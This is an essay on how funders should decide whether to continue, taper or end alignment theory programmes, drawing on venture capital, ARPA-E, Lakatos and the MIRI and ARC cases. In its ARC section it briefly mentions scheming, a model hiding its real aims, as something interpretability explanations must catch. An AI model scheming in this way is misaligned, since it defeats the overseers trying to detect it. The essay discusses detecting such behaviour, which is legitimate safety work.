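If founders dislike failure enough, every investor may tolerate early failure in order to attract them. Then no one funds the most radical projects, even if some founders would gladly risk early termination. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest this could help explain why Europe and Japan produce few radical innovations, though their evidence for this is mostly anecdotal.

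In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, a more "radical" project is a more experimental one, meaning that its first stage reveals more about its prospects. This definition matters a great deal for alignment theory, where a project can be very risky but hardly experimental. A theory with a 2% chance of transforming the field is one example, if two years of work would leave that estimate almost unchanged. The right to stop such a project early is worth little, so little is lost by giving up that right.

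Stopping early can even do harm. For example, a project with the same costs might be worth $4 million after the first stage, whatever that stage's results. A funder who always continues gains $0.5 million on average, but one who stops whenever the first stage produces a meaningless bad sign, which happens 80% of the time, loses $1.1 million on average. A hard kill criterion tied to early publications could have this effect on a theory programme.

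The argument for readiness to terminate does apply to theory programmes whose ideas can be tested early. The imaginary team, for example, could learn a lot in its first month by trying its test for goals on thousands of tiny networks. If the team's founder is unknown and most reviewers think the idea is wrong, a funder may be willing to pay for that month only if it can stop afterwards. A funder that had to promise five years from the start would probably choose someone with a better record.

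Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf treat universities and government laboratories as an exception because they can tolerate failure without needing their projects to make money. A charitable foundation has the same freedom, but its budget is limited. With $35 million, it could take ten of the radical projects through both stages. If it stopped projects that failed the first stage, each would cost $1.1 million on average, and it could start about 32, including 22 that it could not otherwise try. Roughly six would pass the first stage instead of two, while about 25 teams would lose their funding.

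### Funders that end projects early

Venture capital firms that are better at ending failing investments also seem to perform better over the long run. Differences in how firms manage their successful investments do not explain the gap. This is compatible with Tian and Wang's apparently opposite finding, because it concerns investors' returns, while theirs concerns innovation at companies that survived. Investors can do well by abandoning companies that would have produced interesting inventions but no profit.

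Terminating well is also different from terminating often, since a firm that closes the right companies will do better than one that closes many at random. Successful firms may find it easier to close a company because they have more promising ones waiting. About half of the venture-backed start-ups in a sample that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite ended up worth nothing to their owners, so most venture firms get far more practice at termination than an alignment funder with eight theory grants.

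Even venture firms have an incentive to tolerate some early failure. Manso points out that their partners earn most of their pay as a share of any profits, which gives them a reason to keep a company alive after it would be efficient to close it. Founders earn most of their reward years later, when the company goes public or someone buys it, whereas an alignment grant offers no such late reward.

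These lessons come from an unusual kind of project, since Lerner and Nanda warn in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* that only a very narrow band of technologies suits venture investors. A start-up has customers, and each new round of investment sets a price on it. If one investor gives up too soon, another can make money by stepping in, so the market corrects some of these mistakes. It doesn't do this for a theory of agency, because nobody makes money by reviving one.

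ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for risky energy research, is closer to an alignment funder because it doesn't need a financial return. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *ARPA-E Funding Certainty Matters*, ARPA-E supports work that is too early for private investors. Public agencies mostly leave their grantees alone after awarding the money. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, describe how ARPA-E's staff instead manage projects through options to abandon them or to reduce or expand their budgets or timetables. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

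Goldstein and Kearney's description of how ARPA-E handles risk can't show whether the agency would have had more breakthroughs if it had left its grantees alone. In *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the National Academies consider active management and the authority of programme directors important to the agency, but add that such features don't guarantee success.

The evidence on what ARPA-E chooses to fund is more direct. In separate work, Goldstein and Kearney found that its directors tend to pick proposals that experts disagree about, and seem to prefer those that reviewers call creative. The projects' short-term performance did not suffer significantly. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf would predict this of a funder that can stop projects, although the directors might simply be bolder than a committee. Short-term performance is also weak evidence of whether the disputed projects produced more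 of the rare large successes.

ARPA-E's directors can judge progress more easily than funders of alignment theory can, because they can have a battery's storage capacity tested every few months. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the agency's model suits research with a definite mission on technologies at the start of an S-curve, where improvement is slow at first and may then speed up. Alignment theory has a mission but no agreed measure of progress. Its funders can still borrow ARPA-E's range of responses. A director who doubts a programme can cut its budget or shorten its timetable, which frees money for other work without closing it.

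Stopping early is even easier to justify in drug development. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention a Phase I trial, which usually tests a drug's safety in a small number of people, as an example of an informative first stage. If the drug turns out to be toxic at a useful dose, the company can avoid paying for much larger trials, and few people would think it had stopped too soon. Theory programmes rarely get a result that clear unless someone finds a counterexample.

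### When there is nobody else to ask

Alignment theorists have few other funders to turn to, so mistakes in either tolerating or terminating a programme do more harm. Suppose a funder would wrongly end 30% of sound programmes at the first review. If teams could then turn to two other funders with the same error rate and independent judgement, only 2.7% of sound programmes would be rejected by all three. The real figure for alignment is probably closer to 30%, because the few funders in the field consult many of the same advisers.

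Losing a grant is also worse for researchers, at least if they want to keep working on the theory, so *d* in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model is larger. If *d* were $3 million instead of $1 million, the radical project in the table would lose $0.3 million with either kind of investor, and nobody could fund it on any terms. Some theorists could move to a well-paid job at an AI company, which limits the harm to them but may still end the line of work.

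A funder can reduce this cost without promising to continue the programme. The Howard Hughes institute's two extra years of funding let scientists look for other support without closing their laboratories. If $0.3 million of such support cut the cost of being stopped from $3 million to $1 million, the radical project would gain $1.06 million on average, even after accounting for the funder paying for that support in 80% of cases. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf add that failure may carry less stigma where it is common, so a funder that regularly ends programmes and then funds the same people again could make each ending less damaging.

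Continuing to support the same people when their projects end may be the best way to combine tolerance of early failure with readiness to terminate. In Manso's model, a researcher who explores a new method gives it up after one failure but keeps the job and works on something else. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute likewise funds people and lets them abandon a project whenever it stops looking promising. An alignment funder could promise a theorist five years' salary and still expect the theorist's central idea to compete with other ideas after two years.

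The founder of a theoretical programme often believes strongly in one idea. With a secure salary and full control, the founder could spend all five years on that idea even if everyone else has given up on it. The arrangement works better for theorists who have already dropped a favourite idea of their own and can explain what changed their mind.

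## Telling a patient programme from a stalled one

Suppose a theory programme has gone nine years without a result. Its funder can still justify a tenth year, because it expected most of its bets to fail, the cost seems small given the importance of the problem, and another bet may succeed well enough to justify the whole portfolio. These reasons applied in the programme's first year and will apply equally in its thirtieth, so they can't help the funder tell whether the programme is patient or stalled.

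A programme has stalled when further funding no longer has a reasonable chance of producing a result or useful information. The main objection to portfolio reasoning is that people can defend a stalled programme with the same argument they would use for one that only needs more time, so the argument can't help a funder tell the two apart.

MIRI faced a version of this objection when it asked the public for donations at the end of 2025. One reader requested a list of its outputs and spending over several years, and asked which projects had been great successes, how MIRI could tell, and which failures had been justifiable given what it knew at the time. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the organisation wanted to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one at length, and that donors who wanted a specific product should give it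 less. The employee counted the agent foundations work as a clear success, and described a research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing.

That may be a fair verdict, but a bad bet that failed would look the same afterwards, so an outsider can't check it. The employee also thought MIRI's staff were usually about right when they estimated a project's chance of success. Estimates written down before each project began would largely answer the objection, but the employee gave no figures.

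Defenders of kill criteria can make better replies using the arithmetic. A failure that was 90% likely is weak evidence against a programme, but weak evidence adds up. In the standard model, with a breakthrough rate of 0.15 a year, each year without a breakthrough cuts the odds that the idea is sound by 14%. Enormous stakes also don't justify waiting indefinitely if another programme could achieve the same benefit.

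Both replies assume that the estimates stay fixed. In the example of the $50 million breakthrough, funding should end after 8.4 years, but if a supporter decides in year eight that a breakthrough would be worth $100 million, the stopping date moves to 13.2 years. Someone who doubles the estimate every four years will never reach the stopping date. Supporters can make these revisions sincerely, because AI keeps advancing and people keep finding reasons to think the stakes are higher. The objection is therefore strongest when a programme's supporters can revise the estimates after seeing its results.

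### Lakatos's test

Philosophers of science argued about a similar difficulty half a century ago. Imre Lakatos noticed that when a prediction fails, scientists rarely drop the theory, but instead protect a hard core of central assumptions and adjust the less important ones. Newton's followers did this with great success, so patching a theory can't be a fault in itself.

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be right. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did, long after his death. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if its changes only explain away what has already gone wrong.

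A mathematical theory may make no predictions about comets or anything else, but Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics suggests how to adapt the test. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces relates the number of corners (*V*), edges (*E*) and faces (*F*):

$$V-E+F=2.$$

For a cube, corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. One response is to declare that a picture frame isn't a proper solid, which saves the theorem that the result is always 2 but adds nothing. Another is to find the step in the proof that fails, which leads to a more general formula with 2 − 2*g* on the right-hand side, where *g* is the number of holes. This formula also gives the right answer for solids that nobody was thinking about at the start.

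The imaginary team with its test for goals might face the same choice. If the test gives a wrong answer for one tiny network, the team could restrict its theorem to networks unlike that one, or it could work out why the test failed and predict which other networks would also make it fail. If the team then ran the test on those networks and the predictions held, a funder would have some reason to think the programme was still making progress, even with the main theorem unproved.

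A lack of surprising predictions that prove correct counts against a programme, but only slowly, so a funder should not react strongly to the first few years without one. Suppose that in any three years a sound programme has a 40% chance of making such a prediction, and an unsound one has a 10% chance. A funder who starts by giving the programme a 20% chance of being sound should raise that to 50% after one success. Three years without a success should lower it only to 14%, and nine years to about 7%.

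Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of the elements were whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.5, so many chemists considered the idea refuted. In the twentieth century physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Lakatos therefore thought that scientists could rationally stay with a programme that was doing badly if they were honest about its record.

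Paul Feyerabend, Imre Lakatos's friend and critic, replied that the test has no force if scientists may wait for a stalled programme to recover, because waiting a little longer never becomes irrational. A time limit would fix that, but any limit would be arbitrary, because the programme might recover the year after.

Feyerabend seems right about scientists deciding what to believe, but his argument has less force against a funder. A funder can stop paying because it thinks the next year's money would do more elsewhere, without claiming that the idea is false or that anyone would be foolish to continue. The date it sets for stopping will sometimes be wrong, but it can estimate and accept the resulting loss. Lakatos similarly would let scientists persist with a degenerating programme, but thought that research foundations should refuse to pay for it.

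### Judging whether an idea is promising

More recent philosophers have also separated whether an idea is true from whether it is worth pursuing. Will Fleisher (2022) pointed out that people can have good reasons to work on a theory that are not evidence for it, such as that it is easy to test, offers a useful analogy or suggests new experiments. This is consistent with the result that a funder can reasonably stop funding an idea it thinks may well be sound.

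In theoretical work, the ability to suggest new research is an unreliable sign of progress, because a confused programme can produce new questions indefinitely, just as a good one can. Being easy to test is a better sign, but a funder who relied on it would reject much of theoretical alignment research at the start, before it could stall.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed a heuristic for alignment research. He thinks that someone who has made an important breakthrough on a hard scientific problem should be able to explain its key insight in a way that listeners find compelling. Listeners needn't agree that the insight solves the problem, only that it would be a big step if true. Einstein's claim that gravity is equivalent to acceleration passes this test easily.

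Ngo went through the main ideas behind existing alignment proposals and thought none was powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem. He wanted researchers to state which part of a proposal is supposed to overcome the main difficulty, or to admit that the proposal is meant for a world where alignment turns out to be fairly easy. He had spent a long time trying to see which part of the work on eliciting latent knowledge was supposed to translate between an AI's concepts and human ones. When he asked, the main answer was that the translation might turn out to be easy.

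Adam Shimi, who organised Refine, replied that the heuristic was too strong. He expected most great discoveries to depend on an earlier step that didn't look like the right kind of idea at the time. Galileo, for example, had to redefine rest and motion before his arguments for a moving Earth made sense, and this could have looked to his contemporaries like changing the rules. Shimi also thought Ngo had treated his own examples unequally. Ngo had admitted that Turing's machines might have looked like a complicated mess before Turing proved anything with them, but he had judged Darwin and Einstein by their mature theories. A funder who used the heuristic to choose projects would therefore kill many "productive mistakes", as Shimi called them.

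Ngo answered that the big insights came well before the mature theories, by decades in Darwin's case. But he liked the idea of productive mistakes, and said he would be pretty happy if his post merely made researchers admit that they had very little traction and were following their best lead. Shimi agreed with this more modest aim. He called his own claim a prediction about the history of science and asked for counterexamples, which seems right, since both men were arguing from a handful of famous cases.

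Their compromise suggests that the heuristic is more useful for questioning an old programme than for rejecting a new one. In its first year, a team may reasonably be unable to say where the hard work happens. If it gives the same vague answer in its eighth year, the funder has some evidence that the programme has stalled. The main exception is a problem that people solve by combining many ordinary improvements, as another of Ngo's critics argued they had done with spaceflight. A programme working on such a problem might never have a compelling insight to explain, but it should have improvements to show.

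### What a run of failures can reveal

The timing of repeated attempts at the same thing may reveal more than their number. Yin, Wang and colleagues tested this on three large datasets in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019).

| Field | Attempts | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists for the NIH's main type of research grant, 1985–2015 | The NIH funded the application |
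| Start-ups | 58,111 companies involving 253,579 people, 1970–2016 | A stock-market listing or high-value sale within five years of the first venture investment |
| Terrorism | 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations, 1970–2017 | The attack killed at least one person |

The study compared those who failed repeatedly and then succeeded with those who failed and made no further attempt for at least five years. In all three fields, the two groups had failed about the same number of times in a row, and their first attempts had been about equally good. But the gaps between attempts shrank only for those who eventually succeeded, and this difference was already visible by the second gap.

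Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each attempt has many parts, like the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each part, a person either reuses the best version from their last few attempts or makes a new one, which takes time and may be worse. The better the old version, the less likely they are to replace it. Someone who looks back at too few attempts keeps losing good versions and soon stops improving, while someone who looks back further keeps them and spends less time on each new attempt. In one simulation, a person who remembered only the last attempt stagnated, but one who remembered two kept improving. People who stagnate in the model work as hard as the others, but they spend much of their effort replacing parts that were already good.

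The timing of an applicant's first three failures was enough for the researchers to predict moderately well whether the NIH would eventually fund them. Given one applicant who would succeed and one who wouldn't, the prediction ranked them correctly almost 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is impressive for so little information, but a funder would make many mistakes if it relied on this prediction. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a cutoff that keeps 80% of the future successes also keeps about 54% of the applicants who would never succeed.

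The evidence that quality improves is less consistent than the evidence on timing. Among NIH applicants who eventually succeeded, the improvement from first to second attempt was statistically weak (p = 0.093). The comparison also counts everyone who gave up as a failure, though some might have succeeded on the next try.

Theory programmes produce few attempts that a funder can compare. A medical researcher can submit several applications within a few years, and reviewers often score them on the same scale. A theory team that spends three years on each approach needs about nine years to fail three times, and the funder should probably decide before then. It is also often unclear when an approach failed, or whether the next one is a new attempt or a continuation of the last.

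A funder can still look for the behaviour that the model describes. A team may be learning from its failures if its third approach reuses the lemmas and definitions that worked in the first two, and if it finds its mistakes sooner each time. A team that starts from nothing each time probably isn't learning. But reuse can also keep people in a poor position for longer, as Yin and colleagues note, and a theory team is more likely than most to reuse a central idea it should drop.

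### MIRI's 2017 research directions

The people running alignment programmes have mostly relied on their own sense of how the work was going when deciding to end or redirect them. When MIRI and the Alignment Research Center announced such decisions, they didn't mention any condition set in advance.

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research, most of it secret. It hoped to find practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments used to train neural networks. In December 2019 MIRI felt it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

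Soares gave the slow pace as part of the reason. He thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so they should replace a project that was moving too slowly with one that had a real chance of being ready in time. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also reported that MIRI had made less concrete progress than it expected.

Soares and Yudkowsky thought the stakes were about as high as they could be, yet they gave up on their own favourite project after about three years. This is a good counterexample to the claim that theorists with vast stakes in mind will never stop. Believing in a deadline seems to have made them less patient. But the decision depended on the judgement of a few insiders, and they went from steady progress to failure in a year. An outside funder could hardly have predicted this. Open Philanthropy recommended its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, and MIRI expected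 to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year across all its work.

Soares also didn't know why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the theory might have been wrong. These explanations have conflicting implications for anyone thinking of trying again, so other researchers learned little from the failure. Because the work was secret, they couldn't examine it and decide for themselves. Abram Demski, then a MIRI researcher, later wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, which he thought slowed it down considerably. He acknowledged that some people at MIRI disagreed.

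MIRI ended the project gradually. Some staff left, some moved to different experiments, and others stayed to try to rescue the original idea, since Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory. MIRI also considered housing a more varied set of projects because it had become less certain which approach was best. In this case, variety was a response to giving up on a project rather than a reason to keep funding it.

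### The agent foundations team

The 2020 decision left MIRI's older agent foundations research in place. In its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly doubtful that this kind of work would yield significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

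Their stated reason concerned the rest of the world, and they praised the team's work as "stellar". These positions are consistent. If dangerous AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, a theory that needs ten more years has a 74% chance of being ready in time. At 15% a year, the chance is 20%. Raising the forecast from 3% to 15% therefore removes nearly three-quarters of a programme's value, even if the team has done everything its funder hoped for. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was nine years.

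A kill criterion based on the team's results would have missed this, because the results hadn't changed. A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision either. MIRI (2024) expected to end that year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, though it also wanted to hire more people for its new work on public communication and policy.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether the decision was a mistake. One had drafted an open letter opposing it, because the field would want this kind of theory ready when AI systems could help with the research. But after talking to the team, this reader concluded that its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. Another was puzzled that MIRI, which was now campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, would stop supporting research that a halt would give people time to finish.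 This is a strong point, since a successful campaign would undo much of the change in the forecast. Someone from MIRI replied that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep paying for it, but said they were personally glad that the work existed.

There was also a request for a full postmortem of what the programme had achieved and where it had gone wrong, which would help settle part of the dispute. In the exchange about donations, the MIRI employee who called the team a clear success said that it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency. That could all be true and still be a poor guide to what the team would have produced in the next five years. People who defend the team by its influence and people who closed it because of timelines are mostly answering different questions.

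The research continued after the team's funding ended. When Demski wrote about leaving, he had been out of a job for a little over a month and planned to continue much as before. His main interest was the conditions under which an AI that can modify itself would preserve properties such as safety, which the best-received paper in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review had also addressed. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep working on this rather than switch. Dealing with MIRI's decision and then looking for money had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Funders can easily overlook this lost time when they compare stopping with continuing.

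### The Alignment Research Center's change of goal

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows what a funder might lose by stopping too soon, although the outcome isn't known yet. ARC published the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in December 2021. A hard criterion that gave it three years to find a solution would have ended the programme in December 2024. In 2025, ARC reorganised its work around the new goal of outperforming random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) credits the change with most of that year's unusually fast progress, because the new goal was more concrete and more closely tied to useful applications.

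A critic could reasonably call this moving the goalposts. The original problem is still unsolved, and a team that replaces a goal it can't reach with one it can will always seem to be making progress. By 2026 the work had changed so much that, according to the Alignment Research Center, the two most recent public descriptions of it left out a lot of what the Center now considered central.

Lakatos's test is useful here because it checks whether the new goal exposes the programme to failure. ARC's matching sampling principle is that reasoning about a network can always do at least as well as sampling, so one clear counterexample would refute it as stated. This puts a funder in a better position than waiting to see whether anyone solves eliciting latent knowledge, because a failed attempt at that shows only that one more idea didn't work.

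ARC also has some results. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton discussed joint work at the center on estimating the chance that a model will do something very rare. Sampling is bad at this because if a harmful output occurs once in a million inputs, someone who tries 10,000 has a 99% chance of never seeing it. Methods that used the network's internals beat ordinary sampling. The team then moved to theory about simpler networks with random weights.

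Knowledgeable critics still doubt the larger plan. One of them, responding to *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, liked the ideas but wanted ARC to use them to test and improve other people's interpretability work instead of aiming for a universal theory. The person who replied called this probably the best critique of the agenda since the work began. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a more specific doubt about how ARC's method would choose what to leave out when explaining a network. The explanation has to omit most of what the network does, or it would be impossibly long. But it must include scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, even though scheming may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance.

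Someone who had since returned to ARC replied that it had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025. They weren't sure the critic would find the answers more comforting, but thought they were at least bolder. That is mildly encouraging, since bold answers are easier to prove wrong. But it is an insider's opinion, as is the view of ARC's returning executive director, who called the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC* and planned to spend six months pushing it forward. That plan covers how the director intended to divide their time and doesn't include a result that ARC has to achieve.

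### A programme that lost to a simpler method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had firmer evidence when it changed course in March 2025. It had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break a network's internal activity into pieces that people can understand. The team tested them on a practical task where they should have helped, recognising harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training examples. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's internal signals, did better. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority and moved on to other interpretability research.

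The tools still had some use, and might have suited a different task better. But the team could compare them with a simpler alternative, so it didn't have to decide how long to wait for a method that might eventually work. Most alignment theory can't be judged this way, because nobody has a simpler way to do what the theory is for. ARC's new goal is an exception, since anyone can check whether a proposed method beats random sampling.

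## Writing a review rule in place of a hard threshold

Most alignment theory has no simpler alternative to be compared against, so its funder has to decide in advance what evidence a review will use and who will judge it. Setting a review date isn't enough, because when the date arrives, supporters can still choose which results count, raise their estimate of what success would be worth, and leave the decision to the person who made the first grant.

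### What to write down before the grant begins

The funder and the team should start by agreeing on what would count as progress. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026) includes a scheme for managing mathematical research that has five levels of progress. The lowest is correctly identifying a useful connection or a known result. The next four are solving a stated subproblem, finding a method that other arguments can reuse, removing a major obstacle named in advance, and reaching the objective itself. A conjecture that would remove the obstacle doesn't count as removing it until someone proves the conjecture.

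The hypothetical team working on a test for goals could name proving its theorem about networks with one hidden layer as the major obstacle. If the team later narrowed its definition of "goal" until the theorem became easy, a reviewer could see from the record that it had solved a subproblem but not overcome the obstacle. But a team can keep solving subproblems indefinitely, so the list needs at least one item that a team with an unsound idea would probably not achieve.

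The record should also list possible results that would count against the central idea. For example, the test might find a goal in a network that only looks up answers in a table, or a much cruder test might work just as well. Teams will be tempted to choose results that can't happen, so an informed critic should propose some of the items on the list.

Both sides should then forecast how likely each result is by the review date, so that reviewers can check any later claim that everyone expected a run of failures. A team that gave each of three independent results a 10% chance would expect to miss all three 73% of the time, so missing them is weak evidence against the team. At 60% each, it would expect to miss all three only 6% of the time.

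A team can protect itself at review by forecasting low. The funder can discourage this by using the same forecasts to decide whether to make the grant, but that may not work if the funder is hits-based and has already said it accepts long odds. Such a funder should accept long odds only for the final result. A team that can't name any intermediate result it has a fair chance of reaching in three years is asking for time to do groundwork, and should say how much time it needs.

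### Reviewing and renewing

Fixed review dates stop a decision from slipping a few months at a time. Teams can get around them by saving up results for the review or by declaring a new start shortly before it. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* sensibly requires that restarting a subproblem not silently reset its deadline. Three successive two-year attempts at one lemma should appear in the record as six years. The reviewer should also see the original estimates beside the current ones. Anyone who has doubled the estimated value of success since the last review should have to defend the change if the decision to continue depends on it.

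A funder of theory should ask for a fresh, full argument to continue a project but only a short note to change course. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes nearly the opposite rule for AI research agents. When an agent's commitment to a proposal runs out, it can extend the proposal with a one-sentence declaration, but it must get a new proposal approved to change direction. That probably helps agents that would otherwise switch ideas too often, but a theorist devoted to one idea has the opposite problem of staying with it too long.

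Someone who didn't approve the original grant should judge the case, since bringing in a new decision-maker was among the best remedies in the experiments on failing product launches. A good writer can make a stale idea sound new every three years, but the reviewer can guard against this by reading the original record before the new case. The funder can reasonably hold an existing team to a slightly lower standard than a new one, because rebuilding a team is expensive, but it should write that allowance down as a sum of money.

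### Growing, tapering, mothballing or ending

A review can have more than two outcomes, as Goldstein and Kearney describe at ARPA-E. Expanding a theory programme makes sense if a result has made the idea more credible and more people would speed up the work. A theorem can easily make the idea more credible without making extra people useful, if the next step is a job for one person.

Reviewers who disagree usually compromise on a taper, but its benefits are easy to overrate. Suppose a programme costs $0.5 million a year, and the funder cuts this to $0.15 million after year three. The next five years then cost $0.75 million instead of $2.5 million, a saving of 70%. If the breakthrough rate falls in proportion, from 0.15 to 0.045 a year, a sound idea's chance of success over those five years falls from 53% to 20%, a relative drop of about 62%.

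The funder could have bought the same 20% chance for the same $0.75 million by paying for the whole team for 18 months. It would have had its answer three and a half years sooner, so the taper is less of a bargain than it looks. When the rate falls in proportion to the money, a taper only slows the search. Whether a taper is worthwhile therefore depends on how the rate responds to the cut.

| Breakthrough rate after the cut | Chance over five years for $0.75 million | Cost of the same chance at full funding |
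|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 31% | $1.25 million |
| 0.045 | 20% | $0.75 million |
| 0.015 | 7% | $0.25 million |

The top row might describe a founder who does most of the thinking and loses only some assistants. The bottom row might describe a group whose members make progress by arguing with each other. The bottom row seems at least as likely as the top, because $0.15 million doesn't pay for even one full-time person at the $250,000 or more per researcher that Open Philanthropy considered for MIRI.

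A taper keeps somebody available for five years to use any outside news that could arrive, and it gives the researchers time to find other work. It also makes it easy for a funder to avoid ever ending a programme. Eight tapered programmes cost $1.2 million a year, enough to fully fund two others. A taper should therefore have a final date, and the team should need a new result, not just a new argument, to reverse the cut.

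Mothballing means ending the research while paying for whatever a later team would need to restart it. A funder might pay for a full write-up and pay one former team member $20,000 a year to keep up with the subject. If the yearly payment would save $200,000 on a restart, it is worth making as long as the chance of a restart is above 10% a year. The funder should name the event that would justify a restart, because otherwise mothballing is effectively the same as ending the research. There seems to be little evidence about how often mothballed theory programmes restart, and a funder that has never restarted one should assume the chance is low.

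If the funder ends the programme, it should pay for the transition itself. *A Vision of Metascience* (Nielsen and Qiu, 2022) suggests insurance for young scientists who fail to get tenure. If 80% succeed, each dollar of premium can pay out five dollars to those who don't, and $8,000 a year for six years could buy a payout of over $300,000. This wouldn't work for speculative research, because if 90% of programmes fail, each dollar of premium pays out only $1.11.

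Whatever the outcome, the team should publish what it learned, along with the original forecasts and the actual reason for stopping. "We found a counterexample" and "we lost interest" are both respectable reasons, but the next team should draw very different conclusions from them. People will be tempted to present a loss of interest as a counterexample. A funder can hold back a final payment until the write-up arrives, and ask an outsider whether the stated reason rules anything out.

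### When the team reports its own progress

All of these steps rely on information that comes mostly from the team. This matters even if the team is honest, and false reports are also common in some fields. In a 2006 survey, 86% of software practitioners said they had come across them, most often about estimates and project status.

*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016), which cites that survey, examines what a funder should do when it can't check such reports. In the model, a project needs two breakthroughs. Everyone can see the second, but only the team knows when it has made the first, and it has no way to prove this. The team can also quietly spend the money on a pet project.

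A single hard deadline works badly here. Suppose each breakthrough arrives at a rate of 0.3 a year. With a year left, a team that already has the first breakthrough has a 26% chance of finishing. A team that still needs both has a 3.7% chance, so it has little reason to keep trying and will probably turn to the pet project. The funder can't solve this by dismissing teams that report no progress, because then every team would report progress.

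Green and Taylor's best contract starts with a soft deadline, before which the team doesn't have to report anything. If the team then reports the first breakthrough, it gets a short hard deadline for finishing. If it reports none, it goes on probation, during which the clock for finishing stops but the funder may end the project at random. Reporting a breakthrough ends probation and gives the team the same short deadline.

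For a team that never reports progress, probation has to last as long on average as the hard deadline would. With a two-year deadline, this means about a 39% chance of termination each year. A team with nothing to show and no intention of working then expects two years of funding whether or not it lies. A team that wants to succeed has a better chance of finishing if it tells the truth.

| | Reports truthfully | Misreports |
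|---|---|---|
| Team with the first breakthrough | 45% | 38% |
| Team without it | 17% | 12% |

Hiding a breakthrough exposes a team to random termination for no benefit, while a team that falsely reports one gets a deadline too short for its remaining work.

Some smaller results are easier to apply. Requiring a little paperwork for a progress report helps the funder, because the paperwork always falls on a team that lies at the soft deadline and never on one that finishes early. Keeping the team ignorant of its own progress makes the funder worse off. The soft deadline should be later where experts are scarce and can bargain for better terms, as in alignment theory.

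The random termination is harder to copy. Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly uses it, though they think vague warnings about late reports have a similar effect. A funder could secretly draw a random end date, but would then have to honour it, perhaps when the team seems close to succeeding. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects that suffer setbacks, and find that a sponsor who can't commit to a random choice between cancelling and extending gives the contractor more time. This is a version of the objection to portfolio reasoning that a funder free to decide afresh each time tends to extend.

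The team may also influence what it reports. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) considers a team that wants its funding to last and designs its own progress reports. A funder can reduce this problem by writing the review questions itself when it makes the grant.

### Hidden effort and risk

*Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that everyone can see how far the project is from its target. But progress depends on luck as well as effort, and the funder can't see the effort. To encourage effort, the funder has to reward progress. This exposes a cautious team to bad luck, so the funder also has to pay the team for bearing that risk. In the paper's main numerical example, this makes effort five times as expensive to the funder.

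The funder therefore asks for less effort, chooses a less ambitious target and gives up after smaller setbacks than it would if it could see the team working. Some of its impatience comes from this distance, so a funder who works closely enough with a team to know what it does all day can tolerate a worse run of results.

The best stopping rule in this model is a fixed level of progress, with no deadline. The funder doesn't need to commit to it in advance, because it would choose the same level again at any later time. Comparing the two models suggests that hidden effort alone gives a funder little reason to commit in advance, and that being unable to see progress is a stronger reason.

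Bonatti and colleagues also consider a funder who can pay to restart with a new approach. This funder should abandon an approach sooner than it would abandon the whole project, because it has a better fallback. Hidden effort makes the funder restart too readily when a new approach would start close to the target, but may make it stay with a failing approach too long when the new one would still have far to go, as most new theories do.

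In the model, the best way to treat risk also changes as the project advances. Far from completion, the funder should let the team take a faster route that might wreck the project, without penalising it if that happens. Close to completion, the funder should penalise a collapse and weaken the reward for speed. Similarly, an alignment team might reasonably risk its first year on a bold conjecture, then take much more care over a proof that a developer is about to rely on. The comparison is loose because the model assumes that the target is always reachable and that everyone can measure the distance to it.

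### When the models favour a hard deadline

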